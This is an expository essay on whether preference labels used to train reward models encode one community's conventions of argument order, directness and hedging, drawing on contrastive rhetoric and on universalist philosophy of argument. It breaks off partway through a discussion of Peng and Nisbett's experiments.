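# Cultural norms of argument order, directness and hedging in judging the quality of answers

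## What is judged when two answers are compared

Communities of writers and speakers have habits about where to put the main point, how openly to state it and how much certainty to show. Two fields study whether these habits differ between communities. Contrastive rhetoric compares the writing conventions of different languages and cultures, and cross-cultural pragmatics compares how people in different places make requests, disagree or give advice. Scholars in both fields have argued for about sixty years over how large the differences are and where they come from.

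Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on judgements of which of two answers is better. Anyone who compares two answers responds to the wording as well as the content. If the people comparing them share the same habits of argument order, directness and hedging, a model trained on their choices may pick up those habits along with whatever else made the chosen answers good.

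### From a choice to a score

A preference label records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person or a model judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual three-step procedure for training a language model with these labels. First, developers train the model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preference labels and train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that agrees with the labels. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

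The labeller sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. Some early projects offered an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but according to Lambert developers still reduced the result to a binary choice before training. The record does not include the labeller's reason. The chosen answer may also be wrong, since when both answers are wrong the labeller picks the less bad one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that labellers work under instructions, in a cultural context and often short of time, so two reasonable people may disagree.

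Often the labeller is a language model instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, the model receives the prompt, a written principle and two answers marked A and B, and picks the better answer according to that principle.

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a number r, its reward, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the two rewards:

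P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. During training, developers adjust the reward model to make −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) as small as possible on average. This penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding ten to every reward changes no probability, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this procedure is logistic regression on reward differences. Each label records only which answer won, so training has to fit a single reward scale to many such labels.

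That single scale matters when labellers disagree. Suppose two answers differ only in whether the conclusion comes first, and 70% of labellers prefer the conclusion-first version. To fit their choices, the formula gives that version a score about 0.85 higher. Training against the score then raises the share of conclusion-first answers for everybody, including people who would have picked the other version, and can raise it well above 70%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from many people produces a score that reflects whom the developers sampled and how they combined the choices, rather than a neutral "human preference". Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

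### Reasons that occur together

A reward model can predict people's choices well while rewarding features that weren't the reason for those choices. In one hypothetical set of labels, the chosen answer in every pair is better supported and is also the only one that puts its conclusion first. Let the reward be a × support + b × order, where support is 1 for a well-supported answer, order is 1 for an answer that puts its conclusion first, and each is 0 otherwise. The chosen answer's reward is then higher by a + b in every pair, so the labels can determine the sum of a and b but not their separate values. A reward model with a = 2 and b = 0 rewards only support, and one with a = 0 and b = 2 rewards only order, but both fit the labels equally well.

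In a new pair where the well-supported answer gives its conclusion last and the poorly supported one gives it first, the well-supported answer has an 88% chance of winning under the reward for support and a 12% chance under the reward for order. The two rewards agree on the earlier pairs, so more labels on pairs like those cannot show which reward is right.

In real data, the possible reasons for a preference rarely coincide completely, so enough labels can in principle distinguish them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how well this works in practice. They used answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of machine-made preference data in which each answer is rated from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They created their own preference labels with a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and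 instruction-following three quarters, then trained reward models on the texts and labels without the ratings. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the reward model chose correctly in 67.8% of new pairs that kept the correlation and 59.7% of pairs that reversed it. At a correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%.

The correlation between the two qualities explains only part of that drop, because accuracy also fell, from 69.3% to 64.5%, when they were uncorrelated in training. But the gap doubled as the correlation rose, and a correlation of 0.6 is not unusual, since it is 0.63 across UltraFeedback as a whole. Both qualities in the experiment concern content, so the effect of order or hedging can't be estimated from these results, though the same difficulty applies to any two features that tend to occur together.

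When labellers also write the prompts, their preferences can be confounded with the topics they choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon. A reward model trained on their choices cannot easily separate the experts' taste for jargon from a need for jargon in answers to specialised questions. A community with its own favourite topics and manner of arguing would create the same difficulty.

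The opposite problem arises when a feature never varies. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its labellers express. If both answers in every pair put the conclusion first, the labels contain no information about which order the labellers prefer. When a feature does vary and predicts the choice, a model can learn it even if it didn't cause the choice.

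### Order, directness and certainty

Writers on this subject often treat order, directness and hedging as a single feature of an answer. Order is where the main claim comes relative to its support. Conclusion-first order, also called deductive or linear, states the main claim and then the support. Conclusion-last order gives background, cases or reasons before the main claim. The literature calls it inductive, quasi-inductive or indirect, though "indirect" confuses order with directness.

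Directness is how closely the wording of an utterance matches what the speaker means. Someone who wants a window closed is direct if they say "Close the window" and indirect if they say "It's cold in here".

Expressed certainty is how strongly a speaker commits to a claim. Hedges ("perhaps", "I think") weaken that commitment, boosters ("certainly") strengthen it, and a plain statement has neither.

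Suppose someone asks, "Should I keep my bread in the fridge?" The top row of the table is the starting version, and each row below it changes one feature.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Conclusion-first, direct, plain | You shouldn't keep bread in the fridge. Starch firms up faster in the cold, so a loaf goes stale sooner there than on the counter. |
| Conclusion-last | Starch firms up faster in the cold, so a loaf goes stale sooner in the fridge than on the counter. You shouldn't keep bread in the fridge. |
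| Indirect | There are better places for bread than the fridge. Starch firms up faster in the cold, so a loaf goes stale sooner there than on the counter. |
| Hedged | You probably shouldn't keep bread in the fridge. Starch firms up faster in the cold, so a loaf goes stale sooner there than on the counter. |
| Boosted | You definitely shouldn't keep bread in the fridge. Starch firms up faster in the cold, so a loaf goes stale sooner there than on the counter. |

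Moving the conclusion to the end changes the presentation but not the advice or the evidence, so anyone who accepts the original has to accept the conclusion-last version too. The reader now sees the evidence before knowing what it supports, which may well affect how persuasive or tiresome the answer seems. The conclusion-last version still states its point bluntly, so an argument can be direct even when its conclusion comes last.

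The indirect version is harder to classify. Taken literally, its opening sentence means only that better places exist. Most readers will infer the advice from the context of the question, so for them the message is the same. But someone who misses the inference may conclude that the fridge is acceptable, though not ideal. Indirect wording is purely a matter of presentation only when the writer and reader share the convention that links the words to the meaning.

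A hedge can change what the speaker asserts, or at least what the speaker vouches for. In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher van Elswyk argues that a plain statement signals by default that the speaker knows it to be true, and that a hedge replaces this signal with a weaker one. Whether an expression hedges depends on context. "I think you shouldn't keep it in the fridge" is a hedged answer to the question about bread, but in answer to "What is your own opinion?" the same words report the opinion the questioner wanted. *Hedged testimony* describes the difference in terms of relevance: when an expression hedges, the claim that follows it is what matters to the conversation, and the expression only lowers the force with which the speaker offers that claim.

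Less confident wording is sometimes more accurate. In a hot, humid kitchen, mould may spoil a loaf before it goes stale, so the fridge can be the better place for it. An adviser who said that bread "definitely" keeps better outside the fridge would be wrong about that kitchen, while one who said "probably" would have allowed for the exception. Calibration is the match between the confidence expressed and how often the claims are correct. If readers take "probably" to mean about a 75% chance, an adviser who uses it is well calibrated when about three in four of those claims turn out correct. Hedging a claim that is nearly always correct is also poor calibration, because it expresses too little confidence.

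This difference between order and certainty complicates a common way of repairing reward models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the features of an answer into causal ones, which determine its true reward, and spurious ones, such as length or stylistic bias, which the reward model should ignore. In the bread example, a reward model could treat order as spurious without much loss, but not hedging, because a model that ignored "probably" and "definitely" would give a calibrated answer and an overconfident one the same score.

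### Three meanings of "better"

A labeller may prefer one answer because its reasoning is sounder: the evidence is true and supports the claim, and the answer expresses no more or less certainty than the evidence warrants. The labeller may instead have found the answer easier to read because the advice and the grounds for it took less time or effort to find. Or the answer may simply have the form that the labeller has learned to expect from a competent and considerate writer.

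The conclusion-first answer about bread is no sounder than the conclusion-last one, but it is easier to use for someone in the kitchen with a loaf in hand. A reader who was taught that polite writers lead up to advice may find it abrupt. That reader may even find the conclusion-last answer easier, because familiar forms take less effort to follow. This makes it hard in practice to separate how easy an answer is from how well it fits the reader's expectations.

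Labellers do not reliably keep their criteria apart even when asked to. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers, all native English speakers, mark answers for specific kinds of error. As a check, they included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These did badly on relevance, as expected. The workers also marked them as less accurate and more self-contradictory, although the instructions said to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms, so the mismatch should not have affected that rating. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and that it influences their other judgements. Answering the wrong question is a much more blatant fault than presenting an argument in an unfamiliar order, so the result only makes it plausible that unfamiliar form could lower a labeller's opinion of the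 reasoning.

Some developers now divide the judgment into parts by giving an automated judge a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for each prompt, but someone still has to choose the criteria. Lambert reprints instructions for a model that writes rubrics for science questions. The model must include a criterion for order whenever the reasoning should precede the final answer, and rank it as "important". It is unclear from the instructions whether the reasoning should come first because that produces better science or because science teachers expect it.

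The same uncertainty applies to preference labels in general. When labellers favour an answer for its order, directness or confident wording, they may be responding to sounder reasoning, to easier reading, or to the expectations of their own community. The question is how much each contributes, and whether a reward model ends up scoring conformity to one community's expectations as if it were sound reasoning. The convention argument concludes, through a chain of five premises, that it does. Some opponents hold that good argument has the same standards everywhere, and others that communities differ far less than the convention argument requires.

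## The view that preference labels encode one community's conventions

In the early 1960s, teachers at American universities wrote comments such as "Lacks organization" on essays by foreign students who knew English grammar well. Robert Kaplan (1966), in *Cultural thought patterns in intercultural education*, the article that founded contrastive rhetoric, accepted that the essays looked out of focus to an American reader. He attributed this to the students following an order of ideas they had learned elsewhere, which went against what their teachers expected. Like a preference label, such a comment records a verdict without showing whether the reader objected to the reasoning or to its form.

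### Straight and turning lines

Kaplan collected about 700 compositions that students wrote in English over two years. He set aside roughly a hundred from language groups with too few writers and examined the other 598. Speakers of Arabic and Hebrew wrote 129 of them, speakers of East and Southeast Asian languages 381, and speakers of Romance languages 88.

Kaplan described the normal English expository paragraph as a straight line. It usually opens with a topic sentence and then develops it through subdivisions and examples. He illustrated this with a passage by the historian Macaulay, which begins by calling Charles II's palace the centre of political intrigue and fashionable gaiety and then gives a series of examples. Kaplan also counted the reverse order as normal English, with the examples first and a single general statement at the end. By "linear" he meant that every sentence contributes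 to the central idea, so the term covers more than paragraphs that start with their conclusion.

The other groups departed from a straight line of argument in different ways. Arabic-speaking students joined their ideas with "and", "but" and "so", where an English writer would subordinate some ideas to others. In one story about a bicycle, seven of the eleven sentences open with such a word. Kaplan traced the habit to the balanced, parallel phrasing of Semitic languages, which English readers know from the Old Testament. He thought French and Spanish writers had more freedom to digress.

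Kaplan described some "Oriental" writing, by which he meant Chinese and Korean but not Japanese, as circling its subject without addressing it directly. In his example, a Korean student writing a definition of college education defines college, turns to culture, contrasts human progress with that of animals, and ends by stating that college education is too important to need mentioning. "The paper arrives where it should have started," Kaplan wrote. He summed up the patterns in five drawings: a straight arrow for English, a spiral for "Oriental", and broken or zigzag lines for Semitic, Romance and Russian.

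He inferred from these patterns that logic, in the everyday sense of the word, develops within a culture and is not universal. The sequence English readers expect came from Greek philosophy through Rome and medieval Europe, and he called it neither better nor worse than any other. He still wanted English classes to teach it to foreign students, as "a form acceptable in this time and in this place", because American universities would judge them by it.

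The essays are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Kaplan did not report how many followed each pattern, he based the Russian drawing on one translated paragraph, and a learner may digress simply because writing in a second language is hard. Connor (2002), in *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric*, notes that Kaplan later called his early position a "notion". She also reports better evidence from professional writers. Anna Mauranen found in 1993 that Finnish academics put their main point later than native English speakers did, and wrote fewer sentences telling the reader where the text was going.

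### Who makes the connections

In 1987 the linguist John Hinds classified languages by whether the writer or the reader is more responsible for making a text coherent, calling English "writer-responsible" and Japanese "reader-responsible". According to Mok's *Contrastive Rhetoric and the Japanese Writer of EFL*, English readers expect the writer to supply most of the background and state the argument clearly, whereas Japanese writers assume that they share much more knowledge with the reader, so they can drop hints and leave the reader to work out the rest. Hinds reported that Japanese readers admire such prose and enjoy what it leaves unsaid.

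On this view, a full explanation can be a fault. A chapter in an American college textbook, *Whose Job Is It to Make "Good" Writing?*, gives the example of a paper on climate change. According to the chapter, English readers would expect the paper to explain what climate change is, but Chinese or Japanese readers might feel a little insulted that the writer thought they didn't know.

Reader responsibility is separate from argument order, since a writer can put the conclusion last and still spell out every link in the argument. Hinds combined the two in what he called "quasi-inductive" writing, which he found in Japanese newspaper essays and also attributed to Chinese, Korean and Thai. Maynard (2009), in *Principles of Japanese Discourse*, lists its three marks: the writer's purpose appears late, the information relates only loosely to a general topic, and the conclusion need not rest directly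 on the statements before it. The third distinguishes it from ordinary inductive writing, in which the evidence comes first and supports the conclusion.

English readers usually expect a writer to persuade them. According to Rinnert (1995), in *Culturally Influenced Communication Patterns*, Hinds thought that readers in some other languages expect a set of observations to sort and evaluate for themselves. Someone who grades an essay written for such readers as an attempt at persuasion will find it feeble, even if it does what its author intended very well.

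The best-known pattern of this kind has four parts. Its Chinese name is qi-cheng-zhuan-he and its Japanese name ki-sho-ten-ketsu, and it comes from four-line Chinese poetry. Maynard goes through it with a short Japanese text about copying:

| Part (Japanese / Chinese) | What it does | The text about copying |
|---|---|---|
| Ki / qi | Presents the topic | People used to copy information from books by hand, and sometimes made mistakes. |
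| Sho / cheng | Develops the topic | Photocopiers made copying quick and accurate. |
| Ten / zhuan | Takes a surprising turn | Travelling by car is convenient but leaves little impression of a place. A person on foot experiences it firsthand. |
| Ketsu / he | Brings the parts together | Photocopiers are convenient, but copying by hand is sometimes better, because the information stays in the memory and is useful later. |

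To a reader who doesn't know the pattern, the cars are an unexplained change of subject, but a reader who knows it expects a turn at this point and waits for the link. The link is that a fast way of travelling leaves a weaker impression than a slow one, and the same may be true of copying.

A conclusion-first writer would open with the claim that copying by hand is sometimes better because people remember more, then either introduce the cars as a comparison or leave them out. If the cars stay in, both versions give the same grounds for the same claim, and the comparison is weak evidence about memory in both. A labeller who thought the four-part version less well reasoned could only be reacting to its form.

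### Digression and degrees of belief

Conventions also differ between European languages. In *Cultural differences in the organization of academic texts* (1987), the linguist Michael Clyne compared academic writing by English and German speakers and found that the German texts digressed more. A German scholar might leave the main argument to discuss a theory, give some history or argue with a rival school before returning to it.

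English readers tend to see such passages as lapses. *Digression and indirectness in Japanese writing*, which draws on Clyne's work, describes two English conventions that these passages break: writers should move straight towards an explicit conclusion (linearity) and leave out anything beyond the topic (relevance). Whether a digression wastes time depends partly on what the reader wants, since it delays someone looking for the result but helps someone who wants to know where the result stands among competing theories.

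The linguist Anna Wierzbicka made a related case about certainty in *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006). English speakers constantly signal how sure they are of what they say, with expressions such as "I think", "I suppose" and "probably". Wierzbicka connected this habit with the British Enlightenment, especially the philosopher John Locke, who wanted people to separate what they know from what they believe. She objected that English speakers treat it as a neutral human standard, when it has a particular cultural history. If she is right, a judge who prefers an answer for its well-placed "probably" would be applying an Anglo norm without noticing.

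A standard that began in one place can still be a good one everywhere, and Locke's advice is close to what calibration requires. It is also unclear whether English writing is always more cautious than writing in other languages. Connor cites a comparison of psychology articles in which the positions in the English texts were more direct and assertive than those in the Polish ones. English writers may often mark their degree of belief and still state their main claims boldly, so it is too crude to say simply that they hedge more or less than others.

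### English as the measure of knowledge

Karen Bennett, a translator and scholar in Lisbon, gives the view a political form. In *Epistemicide! The tale of a predatory discourse*, Bennett (2007) argues that English academic prose arose in the seventeenth century to serve the new science, spread to the social sciences and humanities, and became so powerful that other ways of knowing now disappear or get absorbed. She calls this destruction of knowledge "epistemicide", a word she took from the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos. In her account, much of this happens through translators and journal editors. An editor decides what counts as knowledge, and a translator who wants the editor to accept a Portuguese text has to remove the features that express a different view of the world.

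Bennett (2014) reports in *Discourses of knowledge* that the English academic style manuals on the market, which she surveyed between 2004 and 2007, agreed closely across disciplines. They recommended clarity, economy, precision, cautious claims and arguments based on evidence. They also recommended that both paragraphs and sentences start with a general statement and then develop it. Portuguese writing in the humanities often has different virtues: copiousness, indirectness, figurative language and a learned or poetic vocabulary. She argues that English-language journals treat the manuals' model as the only valid one and reject work that does not follow it.

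In one of her examples, a Portuguese archaeology abstract starts with surveys of historic boats, local shipbuilding traditions, the region's tourism and the target public. Its subject, a plan for a boat museum, appears only after about 50 words. To make the abstract acceptable in English, the translator reordered the sentence to begin "This paper presents a project". The translation keeps almost all the information, so an editor who accepted this version and rejected the first would be choosing almost entirely by order.

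Another of Bennett's examples is a Portuguese psychologist's text about anorexia, written in 26 short numbered paragraphs, each in a different voice, with lines of poetry between some of them. Publishers have persistently rejected it in English. A translator could not solve this by moving a sentence, because the point of the work is to try to speak from inside the experience. Bennett thinks its rejection deprives English readers of a kind of knowledge. But publishers also consider sales and whether a text fits any category, so a rejection does not show that the editor mistook its form for bad reasoning.

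Bennett's account of French medicine partly undercuts her argument. French doctors struggled to publish in *The Lancet*, and a specialist blamed their style. For example, they disliked repeating a word in consecutive sentences and used synonyms even when a technical term needed to stay the same. Two critics of French writing on health education complained that readers often could not tell who had done what, or with what result. Bennett attributes all this to a different philosophy of knowledge. But a reader who wants to know whether a treatment works needs to know what the treatment was. Leaving that out weakens the case for the treatment in any language, so an editor who objects is not merely enforcing an English taste.

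### The convention argument

None of this work is about language models. The convention argument extends its reasoning from the teacher and the editor to the labeller. It has five premises:

1. Communities differ in the order of their arguments, in directness and in how they mark certainty.
2. Readers grade by the conventions they learned.
3. Preference labels come mostly from people, instructions or models that share one set of conventions.
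4. Reward models learn those conventions as quality.
5. The rewarded conventions are not in themselves better reasoning.

The conclusion is that preference labels encode one community's conventions as better reasoning.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is worth taking notes by hand. One answer follows the four-part pattern, including the part about cars, and the other makes the same points but puts the conclusion first. A labeller who learned to write English essays thinks the first answer rambles and picks the second. Most of the other labellers went to similar schools and make the same choice, so the reward model learns to score conclusion-first answers higher. Since both answers give the same reasons, the reward model has learned a convention about the order in which to present them.

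The harm is clearer when the answers also differ in substance. In the earlier example, a 70% preference for conclusion-first order added about 0.85 to an answer's score. Suppose a useful piece of evidence adds 0.5. An answer that includes the evidence but puts its conclusion last then scores 0.35 less than a conclusion-first answer without the evidence, and the reward model predicts a 59% chance that the weaker argument will be preferred.

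All five premises have to hold, and different evidence bears on each.

**Communities differ.** Premise 1 would be false if skilled writers, working in their own languages on the same kind of text, used the same orders equally often. Connor reports one study that points this way. Ron and Suzanne Scollon compared a single news story in fourteen newspapers from Hong Kong and mainland China, some in Chinese and some in English. They found the four-part pattern, conclusion-first order and conclusion-last order in both languages. This refutes the idea that each language has only one order, though an order could still be more common in one language than in the other. Reader responsibility is harder to test. Salski and Dolgikh (2018) point out in *Reader Versus Writer Responsibility Revisited* that researchers have done little since Hinds to establish what makes a text or a language reader-responsible.

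The kind of text also matters, because most of the evidence for premise 1 comes from essays and academic articles, not chatbot answers. Maynard cites the Japanese scholar Takeshi Shibata, who in 1992 urged writers of business documents, journalism and academic theses to state the conclusion at the start. Someone who enjoys a four-part essay in the newspaper may still want a chatbot to get to the point. If most people in every community want that too, differences in how communities write essays have little effect on preference labels.

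**Readers judge writing by the conventions they learned.** This is a claim about how people judge writing, so counting how they write cannot settle it. Mok thought that Japanese writers rarely used the four-part pattern any more but that it might still shape their sense of good writing. According to Connor, one of the main findings of thirty years of research is that readers' expectations determine what they perceive as coherent. Rinnert adds that readers judge a text incoherent and poor when it disappoints those expectations. The premise would be refuted if readers from different communities were given the same content in different orders and all ranked the versions alike. It would also be weakened if readers noticed an unfamiliar order but set it aside when asked about the reasoning.

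**The labels share one source.** This premise depends on who labels the answers, what they are told to reward, and which models act as automated judges. It would be false if many labels came from people with different conventions whose instructions left the form of the answer open.

A labeller's nationality is a poor guide to the writing conventions they learned. Bennett observes that universities all over the world now teach English academic writing, so labellers in ten countries may have learned the same rules. This supports premise 3 but weakens premise 1, because the more widely schools teach one model, the fewer readers find it foreign. A defender of the view can answer that people often learn to grade by a standard they would not choose for their own reading. A labeller in Lisbon might mark an answer down for its slow opening because the guidelines require it, even though they enjoy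 slow openings when they read at home.

Researchers can test the premise that reward models learn a community's convention as quality by rewriting answers so that only the order of the argument changes, then comparing the scores. If the scores did not change on average, the premise would be false for order, whatever the labellers' habits. Directness and certainty would need separate tests.

Even a clear preference for one order would not show where that preference came from. A more demanding experiment would collect labels for the same pairs of answers from two communities and train a separate reward model on each set. If conclusion-first order raised scores equally in both reward models, the preference would probably come from something the communities share.

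MacKenzie (2015), in *Rethinking Reader and Writer Responsibility in Academic English*, defends the premise that direct writing is a convention rather than better reasoning, against the charge that indirect writing makes readers work too hard. He draws on relevance theory, an account of communication in which a text's relevance depends on what readers gain from it and how much effort it takes to process. He argues that a culture is unlikely to burden its own readers with needless effort, so indirect order causes no trouble for readers who are used to it. The difficulty, in his view, must lie with outsiders who imagine how hard they would find the text.

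This is a prediction from a theory, and Shibata's complaint about meandering prose came from inside Japan. An experiment could show that MacKenzie is wrong if readers who grew up with conclusion-last order caught more errors in an argument when the conclusion came first. Conclusion-first order would then have a real advantage for reasoning, and labellers would be right to favour it.

Premise 5 is also much easier to defend for some conventions than others. It is plausible for argument order, as the text about copying suggests, but not for hedges that improve calibration. A reward for sounding sure whether or not the claim is true would be at best a mere convention.

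Some differences are hard to classify as either convention or quality of reasoning. Connor describes Basil Hatim's finding that Arabic writers often state a thesis, support it and conclude, while Western writers more often begin with a view they oppose and then rebut it. Hatim insists that the Arabic form is no less logical to Arabic speakers. Still, answering a serious objection gives the reader another reason to accept an argument, so a labeller who prefers the rebuttal may be responding to better reasoning.

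Conventions can extend to what counts as evidence, a subject Kaplan includes in the field in *Contrastive Rhetoric*. Connor recounts an interview in which the journalist Oriana Fallaci argued from verifiable facts and Ayatollah Khomeini answered with the words of God and the Prophet. Someone who applied premise 5 to that exchange would have to hold that neither kind of support is better. The convention argument depends only on the weaker claim that moving a conclusion, softening advice or changing the tone of certainty can alter a labeller's choice without improving the argument.

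## The view that good argument has the same standards everywhere

A teacher in Lisbon and a teacher in Chicago may disagree about where an essay should state its main point and still agree that its evidence is weak. Universalists hold that they ought to agree about the evidence, because whether reasons support a conclusion doesn't depend on where anyone went to school. If universalists are right, premise 5 of the convention argument, that the rewarded conventions are not in themselves better reasoning, fails for conventions about logic or evidence. It is harder to say whether it also fails for order and tone.

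### Siegel's case against relativism

The philosopher Siegel (1999) argues in *Argument Quality and Cultural Difference* that an argument is good when its premises give reasons to accept its conclusion. He calls this quality impersonal because it belongs to the argument, whoever judges it, and transcultural because it does not depend on the judge's culture. The relevant assessment is the one a fair-minded judge would make, which may not match any actual judge's. On this view, a badly supported answer remains badly supported even if every labeller on a project prefers it.

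The same argument can still be good for one person and bad for another if they have different evidence. A paper on climate change that leaves out the basic science may be complete for a reader who knows it but not for one who doesn't. So the Japanese habit of leaving shared background unsaid is compatible with a universal standard. A labeller who lacks the background will see a gap that the intended reader can fill.

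Siegel's opponents, among them the philosophers Richard Rorty and David Theo Goldberg, point out that nobody can judge from outside history and culture. They infer that any supposedly universal value is a local one imposed on everyone else. Siegel accepts the observation but rejects the inference, because a person can exchange one perspective for a better one without standing outside all of them. For example, a small child who can count but hasn't learned fractions will deny that there is a number between 1 and 2. A few years later the same child will offer 1.5 and can explain what was wrong with the earlier answer.

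A relativist can reply that the older child is judging by their own standards, and that a convert to a worse view would feel just as sure of having improved. Siegel grants that people always judge the change from their later perspective. His fractions example refutes the idea that people can't move beyond the standards they start with. But fractions are an easy case, and the example helps little with changes of standard that are still in dispute.

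Siegel also argues that a standard can begin in one place and apply everywhere. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely on the next toss. According to Siegel, Harvard logicians in the 1870s thought arguments of this form were good, and Harvard philosophers now think they are bad. That change happened at a particular time and place, but the next toss is independent of the earlier ones in every country. Kaplan traced English habits of reasoning to Greece and Rome and concluded that logic is not universal. By the same reasoning, his conclusion could be wrong even if his history is right.

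Siegel's main argument is that relativists rely on the kind of standard they reject. Someone who argues that quality depends on culture offers premises, and expects people from other cultures to accept the conclusion because of them. That makes sense only if reasons can have force beyond the arguer's culture, which Siegel calls "transcultural normative reach". He borrows an example from Robert Fullinwider. If no perspective is better than any other, calling a history of Columbus "Eurocentric" merely describes it and gives nobody a reason to rewrite it. Similarly, Bennett's complaint about English-language journals counts as a criticism only if the editors should have seen some worth in the work they rejected.

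Some theorists answer that talk of "good reasons" is just a way of exercising power. Siegel replies that this would discredit the relativist's standards as much as his own, and that anyone who believes it can no longer defend it. He admits that a person could consistently hold the view and decline to argue for it.

*From Arguing Within to Arguing Across Boundaries* (1998) raises the more practical problem that cultures may share no neutral ground, and that people who insist on their own first premises may be unable to agree even on what they are arguing about. Siegel can accept this, since failure to agree doesn't show that both sides are right. But it makes his theory less useful for a labelling project, which relies on real labellers rather than a hypothetical fair-minded judge.

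His main argument shows that anyone who argues relies on some standard that crosses cultures. It doesn't identify that standard or give any reason to think it is an American composition teacher's marking scheme, so it also establishes less than a defender of current preference labels would want.

### Reasoning outside the West

Mercier (2011) argues in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning* that people everywhere can recognise a valid inference or a contradiction. A universal standard of argument would be of little use to people without that ability. On his theory, humans evolved reasoning to persuade others and to judge others' attempts at persuasion, so every population should have it.

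The best-known evidence against him comes from Uzbekistan. The psychologist Alexander Luria told illiterate peasants that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. Fewer than 30% inferred that they were white, while younger people who had just started school answered such problems perfectly. Luria concluded that abstract reasoning requires schooling.

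Mercier thinks the peasants could reason perfectly well but saw no point in taking a stranger's word about a place they had never seen. When the psychologist Sylvia Scribner gave similar problems to Maya and Vai participants, some justified their answers from experience ("I don't know the man in person") and others used only what she had told them. Fewer than 2% of the wrong answers came with the second kind of justification. Researchers in Recife, Brazil, found that illiterate adults were more willing to reason from unfamiliar premises when the story was set on another planet. A change of setting can't have taught them logic, so the people who accepted Scribner's premises weren't necessarily better at it.

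Scholars have also claimed that East Asian cultures lack argument, citing maxims such as the line in the *Tao Te Ching* that a good man does not argue. Mercier responds with examples of argument in those cultures. Buddhist monks in China held formal religious disputations from about the fourth to the tenth century, and the losers of debates between Taoists, Confucians and Buddhists could forfeit their temples' property. In a Chinese story from the third century BCE, a man selling shields and halberds claims that nothing can pierce his shields and that his halberds can pierce anything. When somebody asks what would happen if he used one of his halberds on one of his shields, he has no reply. The story makes sense only to readers who see contradiction as a problem.

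Group discussion helps Japanese people solve logic problems, as it does Westerners. If Japanese culture discouraged argument, discussion should help Japanese people less than Westerners. In one experiment in Japan, participants did significantly better on a standard logic problem in groups than they had alone, though practice may account for some of the gain because the group attempt came second. A later experiment there added problems for participants to solve alone, both right after the discussion and some time later, and again found a robust benefit.

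Even young children seem to share some standards. Mercier (2017) describes an experiment in which two people disagreed about which way somebody had gone. One gave a reason, "because I've seen him go in this direction", and the other gave a circular argument, "because he went in this direction". Children aged three to five were more likely to trust the person who gave the first argument. Among Japanese preschoolers, a first experiment found only a trend towards the stronger argument, but an improved version found a significant preference, similar to earlier results from Swiss and Maya children.

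Mercier accepts that people in different cultures can prefer different arguments. He agrees, for example, that ancient Chinese writers preferred to support a claim with historical examples. He also cites an experiment in which Americans and people from Hong Kong chose among three items, one of them a compromise between the other two. The two groups made similar choices until the experimenters asked for reasons. Then the Americans picked the extreme options more often and the people from Hong Kong favoured the compromise. Asking labellers to explain their choices so that they reason more carefully could therefore also bring out cultural differences that a quick choice would not.

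### Two contradictory findings

The main experimental challenge to universalism comes from psychologists who compared Chinese and American students. Peng and Nisbett (1999), in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, proposed that Chinese people tend to look for some truth in both of two opposing claims ("dialectical thinking"), while Americans tend to decide which claim is right. When asked about a conflict of values between mothers and daughters, 72% of the 32 Chinese graduate students found fault on both sides and sought a compromise, compared with 26% of the 34 American graduate students. But Mercier points out that this difference may reflect attitudes to mothers more than attitudes to contradiction.

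Another of their experiments is closer to a preference label. The same students read two arguments against Aristotle's belief that heavier objects fall faster, and said which was more persuasive and which they liked more. Galileo's argument was about a heavy object placed on top of a light one. Together they weigh more, so if Aristotle was right they should fall faster than the heavy object alone, but the light one should also slow the heavy one down, so they should fall more slowly. This contradiction means that Aristotle's assumption must be false. The other argument, a dialectical one, was that Aristotle must be wrong because he ignored surroundings such as wind, weather and height. The students also compared two arguments for the existence of God. Out of four judgements, the Chinese students favoured the dialectical argument 2.22 times on average and the Americans 1.56 times.

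The Chinese students were nearly evenly split, and the groups differed on average by about two-thirds of a choice out of four. The result doesn't contradict Siegel's position, because he never predicted that people would agree. Galileo's argument exposes a contradiction in Aristotle's assumption, whereas the other argument only lists things Aristotle left out and would be no stronger if everyone preferred it. Peng and Nisbett gave all the arguments the same structure, from premises through examples to conclusions, so they tested which kind of reason students liked and not the effect of order.

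In their last experiment, 102 students in Michigan and 136 in Beijing rated how much they believed brief research reports. Some read only one report on each topic. Others read two that seemed to conflict, such as one linking smoking with being thin and one suggesting otherwise. Americans who saw both reports believed the more plausible one more strongly than Americans who saw it alone. Chinese students who saw both believed the more plausible report less, and the less plausible one more, than those who saw only one.

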